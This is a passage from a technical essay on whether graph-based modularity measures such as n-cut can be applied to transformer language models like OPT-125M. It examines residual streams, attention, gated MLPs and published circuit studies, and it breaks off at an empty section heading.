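Connecting every block to every later one removes an artefact of the MLP studies. With two clusters, a deep MLP can get a low n-cut just by separating its early layers from its late ones. If all edges between blocks had equal strength, dividing OPT-125M into its first six and last six blocks would give an n-cut of 0.18 with connections only between adjacent blocks, and 1.09, slightly worse than chance, with connections between all blocks. A low score in the fully connected graph would therefore be harder to dismiss as an effect of depth, though it would not be comparable with MLP scores.

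### Connections that other blocks bypass or erase

A virtual weight describes one direct route through the stream and does not reflect what happens along the way. Suppose a neuron in block 1 writes a vector $v$, a neuron in block 5 reads $v$ and writes $-v$, and a neuron in block 12 reads $v$. If we leave out biases and normalisation, the neuron in block 5 removes exactly what the first one wrote, and nothing from block 1 reaches block 12. The graph of absolute virtual weights still has three strong edges among these neurons. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose reading and writing vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and suggest that some components of real models may do something like this.

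The skip connections also defeat a different approach, which looks for narrow interfaces between modules instead of dense groups. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* hypothesized that modules pass condensed summaries of their work to other modules, and looked for a "tight pass" where the model carries fewer independent signals than its width allows. The method computes the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes, and counts its non-zero singular values. This count is the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions that get through.

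If a block has Jacobian $J$, including its skip connection makes the Jacobian $I + J$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Even if $J$ has a rank of only 100, $I + J$ will usually have the full rank of 768, because the stream carries the original signal past the block. The post concluded that this method would not work on the entire model and examined blocks without their skip connections instead. For an input of two tokens, the first MLP block had about 1,240 non-zero values of a possible 1,536. The block therefore narrows the signal somewhat, but later blocks need not depend on its output, since they also receive the signal that bypassed it.

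### Overlaps that arise by chance

The number of edges would matter less if most of them had zero weight. But at most 768 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in a 768-dimensional stream, and OPT-125M has 36,864 MLP neurons that each read one vector and write another. Most pairs must therefore overlap at least slightly, whether or not the neurons are related.

A simple model gives an idea of the scale. The product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its average absolute value is approximately

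$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 768}} \approx 0.029.$$

Each neuron has edges to the 3,072 neurons in each of the 11 other blocks, or 33,792 edges in all. If its overlaps were random, the strengths of these edges would add up to about 970. An edge between unit vectors has a strength of at most 1, so a few real connections would make up a tiny part of the neuron's degree.

To see what this does to the n-cut, suppose that an invented network has the dimensions of OPT-125M but not its weights, and that its neurons form 12 equal modules spread evenly over the blocks. Each neuron has ten real connections of strength 1, all within its own module, and random overlaps with every other neuron outside its block. We can calculate the n-cut of this network under three rules for turning virtual weights into edges.

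| Strength of an edge | Total from chance, per neuron | Share from real connections | n-cut of the 12 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute virtual weight | 970 | 1% | 10.9 |
| Squared virtual weight | 44 | 19% | 9.0 |
| Absolute virtual weight, ignoring values below 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

A random partition into 12 clusters scores about 11, so under the rule from the MLP studies, modules that are perfectly separate in their real connections would score barely better than random. Squaring helps because it shrinks small numbers more than large ones, and it better matches how unrelated signals combine. If all 33,792 neurons in the first 11 blocks had uncorrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1, their random overlaps with a neuron in the last block would produce an input with a standard deviation of 6.6, the square root of 44, so the figure of 970 greatly overstates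 the interference.

The threshold works best in this example because the real connections are so strong. A random overlap exceeds 0.2 at most about once in 30 million pairs. If each neuron instead had 100 real connections with strengths just above 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 would delete them all. Lowering it to 0.1 would keep them, along with about 190 chance overlaps per neuron. Real models probably have connections of many strengths, and their vectors are not random, so this calculation cannot be used to choose the right threshold for them. But it does show that the number of edges alone does not rule out virtual weights. The problem comes from adding up absolute values without subtracting the total expected by chance.

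### Residual networks for images

Like transformers, the ResNets that Filan and colleagues clustered have skip connections, and all three were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. But they are a poor precedent for applying the graph definition to a residual stream, because of both their architecture and the way the researchers drew the graph.

Filan and colleagues define edges only between neurons in adjacent layers. This definition does not specify how to treat a channel that also feeds a later layer through a skip connection. Hod and colleagues, who extended the method, state in a footnote that when a unit feeds several layers, they treat these inputs as separate neurons. The earlier study presumably did the same, since both come from largely the same researchers.

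This rule makes a network easier to divide. Suppose a channel has one edge of strength 1 to a layer in cluster A and another to a layer in cluster B. If the channel is a single node, it has to join one cluster, and its edge to the other counts against the partition. If it is split into two nodes, one can join each cluster, and neither edge crosses between them. The rule helps the shuffled networks too, so it does not explain why the trained ResNets scored lower. But a stream is difficult to divide because many layers share it, and the rule removes that sharing from the graph.

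The architectural difference is where the nonlinearity acts. The common version of a ResNet block, as in Debian's *resnet_common.py*, adds the block's output to the skip connection and then applies ReLU to the sum. ReLU acts on each channel of the stream separately, so rotating the channels would change the function. A later version, published in the machine-learning library Objax, has no ReLU after the addition. But each channel still has a special role, because each block starts by normalising every channel of the stream separately and applying ReLU to it, before any matrix mixes the channels.

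A transformer always applies a full matrix between the residual stream and the next nonlinearity, and this matrix can absorb a rotation of the stream. Whichever version of the ResNet Hod and colleagues used, its channels were natural nodes, unlike the coordinates of a transformer's stream. Even so, a typical cluster in ResNet-18 mattered slightly less than a random group of channels under all four of their clustering methods.

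### Axes that training favours

Even if the architecture treats all directions in a transformer's residual stream alike, training does not. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* gives an informal example, plotting single coordinates of the stream at each layer for ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In OPT-2.7B, coordinate 13 separated the texts clearly, while coordinates 69 and 256 separated them less well. In OPT-125M, some coordinates showed a hint of separation and others looked random. The coordinates were not chosen systematically, and the post notes that directions not aligned with the axes might be more informative.

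Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether the axes of the stream are arbitrary in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They used kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher if a few values are far more extreme than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a typical stream vector should look roughly like draws from a bell curve. In trained transformers, a few coordinates were much larger than a bell curve would produce. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust the weights.

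Adam adjusts each weight separately, dividing its update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the line of (3, 4), whatever axes we use. On its first step, Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along the line of (1, 1). If we rotated the axes so that the gradient was (5, 0), Adam would move along the line of the gradient. Its path therefore depends on the axes, and over many steps the weights can come to align with them.

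Later work supports this explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them. They report that this reduced the kurtosis of the activations from 1,657 to 3.1, close to the normal distribution's value of 3. The models still worked, so the extreme coordinates do not appear to be necessary for language modeling.

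The optimiser may not be the only source of preferred directions in networks with a residual stream. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a related pattern, in which the weight matrices of neighbouring layers respond most strongly to similar directions. Its title attributes the pattern to residual connections and broken rotational symmetry. The experiments use a 16-layer MLP with residual connections and 256 neurons per layer. They compare ordinary activation functions with one that treats all directions alike, and with fixed linear operations that favour the axes. They also vary the optimiser and inject rotations into trained networks. An MLP with a residual stream can therefore raise the same questions about axes as a transformer.

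These findings weaken the claim that a stream's coordinates are arbitrary, since anyone who inspects a trained model can tell its original axes from random ones. They are much weaker support for using all 768 coordinates as nodes. A few extreme coordinates do not imply that the rest have separate functions, and high kurtosis is not evidence that neurons divide into groups that use different coordinates. Changing the optimiser can also remove the pattern, so two models of similar ability could get different scores for reasons unrelated to how their computation is divided.

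A direct test would compare the n-cut of a trained model's graph in its original axes with the n-cuts of many randomly rotated copies. All the copies would compute the same function, so a lower score for the original would show that its connections align with the axes. If the original scored no lower, the coordinates would be no better as nodes than any other set of directions. Virtual weights would then be the better starting point, provided the measure corrects for chance overlaps.

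## The obstacle of attention

Virtual weights connect neurons at the same position in a text. Information from other positions arrives only through attention heads, and the strength of those connections depends on the text as well as on the learned weights. A head computes this strength by multiplying two stream vectors, so each vector's effect depends on the other and no single number describes it. Because the model applies the same weights at every position, a graph could include each neuron either once or once per token.

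### Edges that change with the text

If a stream has one dimension and a head's query, key, value and output weights are all 1, the score between two tokens is the product of their stream values. In the following two-token texts, the last token is "sky", which has a value of 1. In "blue sky", where "blue" also has a value of 1, both scores are 1 and the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5. In "night sky", where "night" has a value of 3.20, the score for "night" is 2.20 higher than the score for "sky". This gap is about ln 9, so "night" gets nine times the weight of "sky", or 0.9 against 0.1. In "open sky", where "open" has a value of −1.20, "open" gets a weight of 0.1 and "sky" gets 0.9.

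We can draw the attention head as a graph with two nodes per token, one for the token's residual stream value and one for what the head adds to it. The edge weights are the attention weights. The first token can attend only to itself, so that edge has a weight of 1.

| Text | Weight on the opening token | Weight on "sky" | n-cut of the division by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue sky" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
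| "night sky" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.13 |
| "open sky" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The parameters are the same in every row, but the n-cut ranges from near-perfect separation to slightly worse than the chance level of 1.

In an MLP, the weight between two neurons gives the exact effect of one neuron's activation on the other's sum, whatever the input. This is true even though the MLP's behaviour also depends on its input, since a ReLU neuron with a negative sum outputs zero. In an attention head, only the value-output map $W_OW_V$ is fixed, and the head multiplies it by an attention weight that varies with the input and can be anything from 0 to 1.

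This attention weight also depends on other tokens, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If another token with a value of 3.20 comes before "night sky", the weight that "sky" gives to "night" falls from 0.9 to 0.47, although neither word has changed. The effect of changing a token's score also depends on its current weight. A small rise in the score increases the weight by 0.25 times as much if the weight is 0.5, but by only 0.09 times as much if it is 0.9. These figures follow from the softmax derivatives in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026).

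Real models show the same dependence on the text. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in three language models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with the right name. The circuits fell into distinct clusters by type of prompt. In GPT-2 Small they depended heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes of wording. Across translations of the task, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them often differed by language, so the nodes were more stable than the edges, at least on this task.

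### Scores as products of two vectors

Leaving out biases, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in OPT-125M is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

Mathematicians call this a bilinear form because it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The effect of $x_j$ on the score therefore depends on $x_i$. In the one-dimensional example, if the value of "sky" were 0, its score for "night" would be 0 whatever the value of "night". If the value of "sky" were −1, raising the value of "night" would lower the score.

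In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. In one set of attention heads, features for "yellow" at the later position and "banana" at the earlier one combined to raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" combined to lower it. An edge from "banana" to these heads would therefore need a positive weight for the yellow question and a negative weight for the red one.

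A graph could represent the interaction with an edge that joins three nodes: a neuron that writes at the later position, a neuron that writes at the earlier position, and the head. For neurons $a$ and $b$, its weight would be

$$T_{ab} = \frac{(w^{\text{out}}_a)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w^{\text{out}}_b}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

This number depends only on the learned weights, and rotating the stream does not change it. But OPT-125M has about 57 billion such three-way weights, compared with 623 million virtual weights between its MLP neurons. The n-cut and Q are defined for edges between pairs of nodes, so they would also have to be redefined for three-way weights.

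Part of the score does reduce to ordinary edges. The query and key maps of OPT-125M have biases, and the query bias adds a term that depends only on the token at position $j$. This term gives the head a general preference for certain tokens, and Kamath and colleagues saw heads that seemed to favour names in this way. The key bias adds the same amount to the score of every token that position $i$ can attend to, so the softmax cancels it.

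This cancellation makes it hard to measure an interaction's strength from its three-way weight. An interaction that adds 5 to every score changes nothing, while one that adds 1 to a single score may change where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues warn that query-key weights are not comparable between different queries, and see no clearly right way to normalise them.

Discarding signs would also do more damage than in an MLP. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 models, splitting each head's bilinear form into a symmetric part, which gives the same score when the two vectors are swapped, and a remainder. The symmetric part always had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, and O'Desky proves that this follows from the query-key construction for almost all weights. A head in OPT-125M would have 64 directions in which similarity between the two vectors raises the attention score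 and 64 in which it lowers the score. Taking absolute values would erase this difference.

O'Desky finds that trained forms generally have a large effective rank, so one pair of directions usually cannot represent the whole form. Individual attention decisions may be simpler, since most of the signals that Franco and colleagues traced used a single direction from the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix.

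Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so each head uses a different bilinear form for each distance between tokens. OPT-125M instead adds positional information to the embeddings, so each of its heads has only one form.

The 64 coordinates inside a head are no better as nodes than the coordinates of the residual stream. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$, and transform the biases in the same way, without changing any attention score.

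### Products inside gated MLP blocks

The gated MLP blocks of Llama 3 and similar models also multiply two readings of the stream. Each neuron has two reading vectors, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$h = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

A gated neuron's activation is the product of its gate $\sigma(g \cdot x)$ and $u \cdot x$, so when the gate is 0, the activation is 0 whatever $u \cdot x$ is. An earlier neuron has two virtual weights to a gated neuron, one through each of the reading vectors $g$ and $u$, and the effect of each weight depends on the rest of the gated neuron's input.

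*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) studies a simpler version of these blocks that omits $\sigma$, so each activation is a product of two linear functions. It extends Elhage and colleagues' equations to a one-layer transformer with such blocks. The resulting equations are manageable, but they describe how pairs of inputs interact, and reducing each interaction to two separate edges would lose that information.

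Gating is a milder problem than attention, since both factors come from the same position and no other token competes with them. But gated neurons still have the same rescaling problem as ReLU neurons, because we can multiply $u$ by any non-zero number and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function, whatever $\sigma$ is.

### One node per neuron or one per token

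OPT-125M has 36,864 MLP neurons if we count each neuron once rather than once per token. On a text of 512 tokens, each neuron computes 512 activations, about 18.9 million in all. At the full training length of 2,048 tokens, the total is 75.5 million. The number of attention weights grows faster, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of token pairs.

If a graph has a separate node for every activation, clustering may find stretches of text instead of functions. Without attention, the copies of the network at different tokens would be separate networks, and dividing the graph by token would give an n-cut of 0. The n-cut also changes with the length of the text. Suppose a head attends equally to every token available to it. In a graph with two nodes per token, like the one for "sky", dividing the text into halves gives an n-cut of 0.53 for two tokens, 0.64 for four,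 and about 0.79 for a long text.

Filan and colleagues represented each channel of a convolutional network as a single node for all positions. The same approach would work for the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, but it is harder to apply to attention. A convolutional filter has a fixed weight for the pixel immediately to the left, whereas an attention head has no fixed weight for the previous token.

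Using one node for all positions can also hide differences between them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods for finding circuits treated a component as equally relevant at every position. Its method distinguishes positions, and it handles texts of different lengths with a schema that marks spans of tokens with similar meanings in each text, such as a person's name. The resulting circuits offered a better trade-off between small size and faithfulness to the model's behaviour. A schema gives the graph a fixed size without merging all positions, but it requires texts that share a structure, so it would be difficult to apply to language in general.

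Pochinkov and a co-author, Fowler, had made the size of the graph their main objection in *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*. They argued that there is no particularly good way to choose it, and that a width of one token "makes the attention block an identity transform". This last claim is wrong. With one token there is only one score, so the softmax gives it a weight of 1, and the attention block (without biases and normalisation) computes

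$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, x.$$

This is a linear map, and it would be the identity only if the 12 matrix products happened to sum to the identity matrix. Their objection still holds after this correction. On a single token the query and key matrices have no effect, so a one-token graph leaves out everything that determines where a head attends. A graph needs at least two tokens to include this, and nothing in the architecture makes two a better choice than 200.

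### The search for a bottleneck

Pochinkov and Fowler looked for a bottleneck using the Jacobians of single blocks instead of a graph. For the first MLP block of OPT-125M, the Jacobian had about 1,240 non-zero singular values out of 1,536 on two tokens, and about 9,200 out of 26,112 on 34 tokens.

These counts average 620 per token for the short input and 271 for the longer one. There is a simple explanation for why an MLP block would show a limit that varies like this. If we leave out normalisation, its Jacobian at one token is

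$$J = W_2\, D\, W_1,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The rank of $J$ cannot exceed the number of active neurons. An average of 271 would fit a text that activates about 9% of the block's 3,072 neurons at each token. The limit is then probably a result of which neurons the text activates, and says little about whether the block passes a condensed summary to another module. The post also reports that the count varied a lot from layer to layer.

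For attention, the researchers found no clear limit with either input. This is unsurprising because the 12 heads together can write to all 768 dimensions at a position, although each head can write to only 64. The post mentions a slight kink at about 2,200 in the two-token plot. But a Jacobian with 1,536 rows and columns has only 1,536 singular values, so either the 2,200 figure or the description of the matrix must be mistaken.

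Longer texts were impractical. For $T$ tokens, the Jacobian has $(768T)^2$ entries, which at four bytes each take up 9 megabytes for two tokens and 2.7 gigabytes for 34. The computation took about five seconds for the short input and 20 minutes for the longer one. The post considers going up to 768 tokens, where the matrix would have

$$(768 \times 768)^2 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{11}$$

entries. It gives this as "0.34 Billion", but the correct figure is about 0.35 trillion, which matches the post's own estimate of 1.4 terabytes. The post also puts the growth in memory at the fourth power of $n$. That holds if the number of tokens and the width of the stream grow together, but for a given model, memory grows with the square of the text's length. An analyst could process an MLP block one token at a time and avoid most of this cost, but attention connects the tokens.

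### Ways to get fixed edges

Averaging the attention weights over many texts gives a single graph for the whole model, but it hides how a head responds to particular texts. If half of the texts resemble "night sky" and half resemble "open sky", the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for a head that always divides its attention equally. The averaged graph also depends on the choice of texts, unlike the weight graph of an MLP. Averaging may be reasonable within one type of prompt, since Franco and colleagues found that circuits fall into clusters.

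Attention weights may not be the right thing to average either. Barez and colleagues mention a debate over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model. A head can give a token a weight of 0.9 and still take almost nothing from it if the value-output map sends that token's vector close to zero. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) averages something closer to a head's effect, the similarity in direction between its output and a vector for a concept, such as "French", across a set of relevant texts. It defines a module as the heads with the highest average similarity. This produces a fixed group of heads, but no edges between them to show whether the group is separate from the rest of the model.

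Another option is to freeze the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. In a model with only attention blocks, the next-token logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses this idea to calculate the exact edges between features for a given pattern, then traces the causes of important attention scores in a separate step.

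The frozen edges apply to only one text, and they leave out the effect that a token has by changing the pattern. For an earlier position $j$, the full derivative of a head's output at position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V\left[I + \frac{(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\,(W_K^\top W_Q x_i)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right], \qquad \bar{x}_i = \sum_m \alpha_{im} x_m.$$

Freezing the attention pattern keeps the identity matrix $I$ and drops the fraction. In "open sky", the frozen edge from "open" to the output at "sky" is 0.1, so a small increase in the value of "open" should raise the output by a tenth as much. Instead, the increase lowers the output by about a tenth as much, because it shifts attention to "open" from "sky", which has a higher value. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their group's earlier frozen graphs were useless for many prompts because they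 omitted the causes of attention.

Another option is to leave out the attention pattern and use only the value-output map. The edge from neuron $j$ to a later neuron $i$ through a given head is then $w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot W_O W_V w^{\text{out}}_j$. This graph has a fixed size and requires no text, so it is the closest of these options to the MLP definition. Ordinary rotary embeddings do not affect the map, but *RoVE* (2026) proposes a variant of attention in which the map also changes with the distance between tokens.

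This graph does not show when a connection is in use. In a small one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that a head could promote both "keep… in mind" and "keep… at bay". The value-output map links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but only the query-key part shows that the head attends to "keep" from words such as "in" and "at". A head might have a strong value-output connection to a module but almost never attend to the tokens where that module writes. The graph also misses cases in which one head changes where another attends. Elhage and colleagues stress that these interactions involve more than moving information.

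Heads may not be the right units for any of these graphs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, some of which span several heads. The pieces are the same for every text, but their importance varies by token, and a separate network estimates it on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding the pieces and their importance requires running the model on data. The method has been applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

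## Graphs that have been built for transformers

Researchers have built graphs of transformers despite these obstacles. They get definite edges by leaving out part of the model, restricting the graph to particular texts, or training a new model with a simpler graph.

| Kind of graph | Nodes | Edges | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight matrix | Inputs and outputs of the matrix | Squared weights | Connections between matrices |
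| Component circuit | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Effects found by intervention | Detail inside components, and independence from data |
| Attribution graph | Features or neurons active on one prompt | Activation times a frozen weight | Other texts, and the causes of attention |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Neurons, attention channels and stream coordinates | Non-zero weights | Efficiency, and direct use on existing models |

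### One weight matrix at a time

The nearest relative of the MLP method comes from Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They take a single weight matrix, divide its inputs into $k$ clusters and its outputs into $k$ clusters, and pair each input cluster with an output cluster. Their clusterability score is the share of squared weight that falls inside the pairs:

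$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same pair}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

For the first matrix of the six-neuron network, with weights of 1 along the tracks and 0.1 between them, $C$ is 2/2.02, or 0.99. If the clusters are equal in size and the weights have no structure, $C$ is about $1/k$.

The clustering method adapts the spectral method of Filan and colleagues to a graph whose edges run only between two sets of nodes. It divides each entry of the matrix by the square roots of its row and column totals, then computes the singular vectors. K-means groups the nodes in one set by their entries in the left singular vectors, and those in the other set by their entries in the right ones.

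On a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave a $C$ of about 0.6 for two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces highly enmeshed clusters. But the score is hard to interpret because $C$ does not correct for clusters of unequal size. If all the weights were equal, two clusters that held 72% and 28% of the nodes on each side would also score about 0.6.

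They also give scores for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two epochs of training for clusterability.

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Three of the scores in the "before" column are below chance, which should not happen if the clusters are well paired. Over all the ways to pair $k$ input clusters with $k$ output clusters, the average of $C$ is exactly $1/k$, so the best pairing must score at least that. The printed algorithm runs k-means separately on each side and does not pair the resulting clusters. If the scores came from this algorithm, they may understate how clusterable the original model was. If they came from the fixed clusters used in the training method, almost any untouched model would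 score near chance. Either way, the column is weak evidence that Pythia-70m has no clusters.

The training method divides each matrix into equal blocks of neighbouring rows and columns, then subtracts a multiple of $C$ from the usual loss. This penalty pushes the weights outside the paired blocks towards zero. The method does not search for clusters first, because the researchers found that a good starting division made no lasting difference.

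A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder), and all its matrices became completely clusterable. In GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the MLP matrices that read from the residual stream could become more clusterable before performance suffered than those that write to it, except in the first layer.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the resulting clusters specialise. On CIFAR-10, for example, one cluster seemed necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. The current version, which adds experiments with Gemma on chemistry questions, concludes that clustered models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, but that they have smaller circuits.

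The GPT-2 experiment shows how easy it is to confuse specialisation with redundancy. The researchers kept one of four clusters on at a time and checked which predictions survived. The main text of the earlier version says that most examples in the clustered model need only one or two clusters, but the appendix says the same numbers count the clusters that fail when they work alone. If so, for many examples only one cluster failed and any of the other three was enough, which means the clusters had not divided up the work on those examples.

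The evidence for smaller circuits comes from pruning CIFAR-10 networks down to the connections needed to recognise a given class. The circuits of ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those of clustered networks, so clustering made circuits about 38% smaller. Some of this reduction may follow automatically from the clustering. With four equal clusters, a $C$ near 1 means that three-quarters of the weights in a matrix are close to zero, and pruning can remove those even if the clusters don't have different functions.

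Scoring each matrix separately avoids the problem of paths through the residual stream, but high scores for individual matrices do not imply modules that span the model. Suppose the stream has four coordinates. In block 1, one cluster of neurons reads coordinates 1 and 2, and the other reads 3 and 4. In block 2, one cluster reads 1 and 3, and the other reads 2 and 4. If all these weights are equal, both reading matrices have a $C$ of 1. But each cluster in block 2 takes half its input from each of block 1's two groups of coordinates. If we apply block 1's division of the stream to block 2, the $C$ of block 2 falls to 0.5, which is chance level.

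Skip connections carry every coordinate to every later block, so modules that span OPT-125M would need a single division of its 768 coordinates that suits the matrices of all 24 attention and MLP blocks. Each MLP block would also need a single division of its neurons that suits both its reading and its writing matrix. When the matrices are clustered independently, there is no reason to expect the divisions to agree.

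If training uses fixed blocks and assigns each coordinate of the residual stream to the same cluster everywhere, a one-layer model with a residual stream of width 128, four heads and four clusters could amount to four narrow transformers side by side, each with 32 coordinates and one head. In their language models, however, Golechha and colleagues clustered only the MLP matrices, so attention could still mix the clusters.

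The score also depends on the stream's axes. In the earlier example of two neurons that each read one coordinate, rotating the stream by 45 degrees lowers $C$ from 1 to 0.5. The training penalty solves this by favouring particular axes, but the problem remains for a model that someone else has already trained.

### Circuits of heads and MLP blocks

Most research on circuits uses a coarser graph that covers the whole model. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. Researchers then look for the small part of this graph that the model needs for a given task.

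Researchers usually test which components and edges matter by copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", the right answer is "Anna". If the second "Tom" becomes "Anna", the right answer becomes "Tom". To test one attention head, researchers copy its activation from the changed prompt into a run on the original. If the head matters, the model's score for "Anna" will fall relative to its score for "Tom". Restricting the copy to one path between two components tests a single edge.

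This graph doesn't require summing millions of tiny virtual weights or choosing special axes, because replacing a component's entire output has the same effect however we rotate the residual stream. But its edges depend on a task and a set of prompts. Circuits also have to meet a different standard from modules. A circuit must be sufficient to perform its task, but it can have any number of connections to the rest of the model, and circuits for different tasks can overlap.

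Circuits for different tasks can overlap a great deal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with one in which GPT-2 Medium has to give the colour of an object from a list. When they kept the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 heads (78%) were the same. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the text. The main difference is in the step between, where heads steer the copying heads away from certain words in the name task and towards certain words in the colour task.

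The model gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues raised this to 93.7% by adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit. The result suggests that the shared heads form a reusable mechanism for choosing among alternatives, at least in these two tasks.

In a broader test in 2026, Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions. They used 1,000 examples per task and selected the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effect on each example. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with single MLP neurons.

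They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same nodes recur across examples of a task) and specific (removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does). The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average lost when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed. EAP-IG and RelP are fast methods for estimating a node's effect from gradients or similar signals.

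| Nodes | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore stable, but they are barely specific to their tasks. For example, removing the circuit for addition harms an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons have the opposite problem, because most of each example's circuit is different from the next one's. The 3.9% that recurs still amounts to roughly a thousand neurons, and removing a task's recurring neurons usually hurts that task badly.

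The large overlap comes mainly from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it can easily take part in every task while using different neurons for each. A graph that treats the block as a single node can't show whether the tasks use different neurons.

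The same explanation does not cover the overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because they compared only attention heads. But Li and Subramani's result does suggest another reading of that overlap, which is that two tasks may share components because the model needs those components for almost anything, rather than because the tasks use the same algorithm. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to remove the shared components and test unrelated tasks as well.

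Li and Subramani found that removing only the components in one task's circuit but not in another's usually hurt performance on that task no more than on the others. The exception was addition, whose exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component graph can therefore sometimes reveal a fairly separate part of the model.

The nodes in the graph also depend on the method, and changing the method changed them more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no shared nodes and 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

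The effect of intervening on even a single component depends on the type of intervention. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares replacing an activation with one from another prompt and setting it to zero. In one test, GPT-2 small completed the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Replacing the first MLP block's output at the last position with its output on a prompt about a carnival in Cologne moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

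Across 500 pairs of prompts about facts, the average squared effect of swapping this block's output was 2.3 times that of setting it to zero. The block ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks by swapping but ninth by zeroing. Guo and colleagues suggest that a wrong signal does more harm than no signal when a component carries content that later blocks use. For other components, the absence of a signal does more harm. A single edge strength can't represent both effects, so two researchers could draw different circuits for the same model and task without either making a mistake.

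### Attribution graphs

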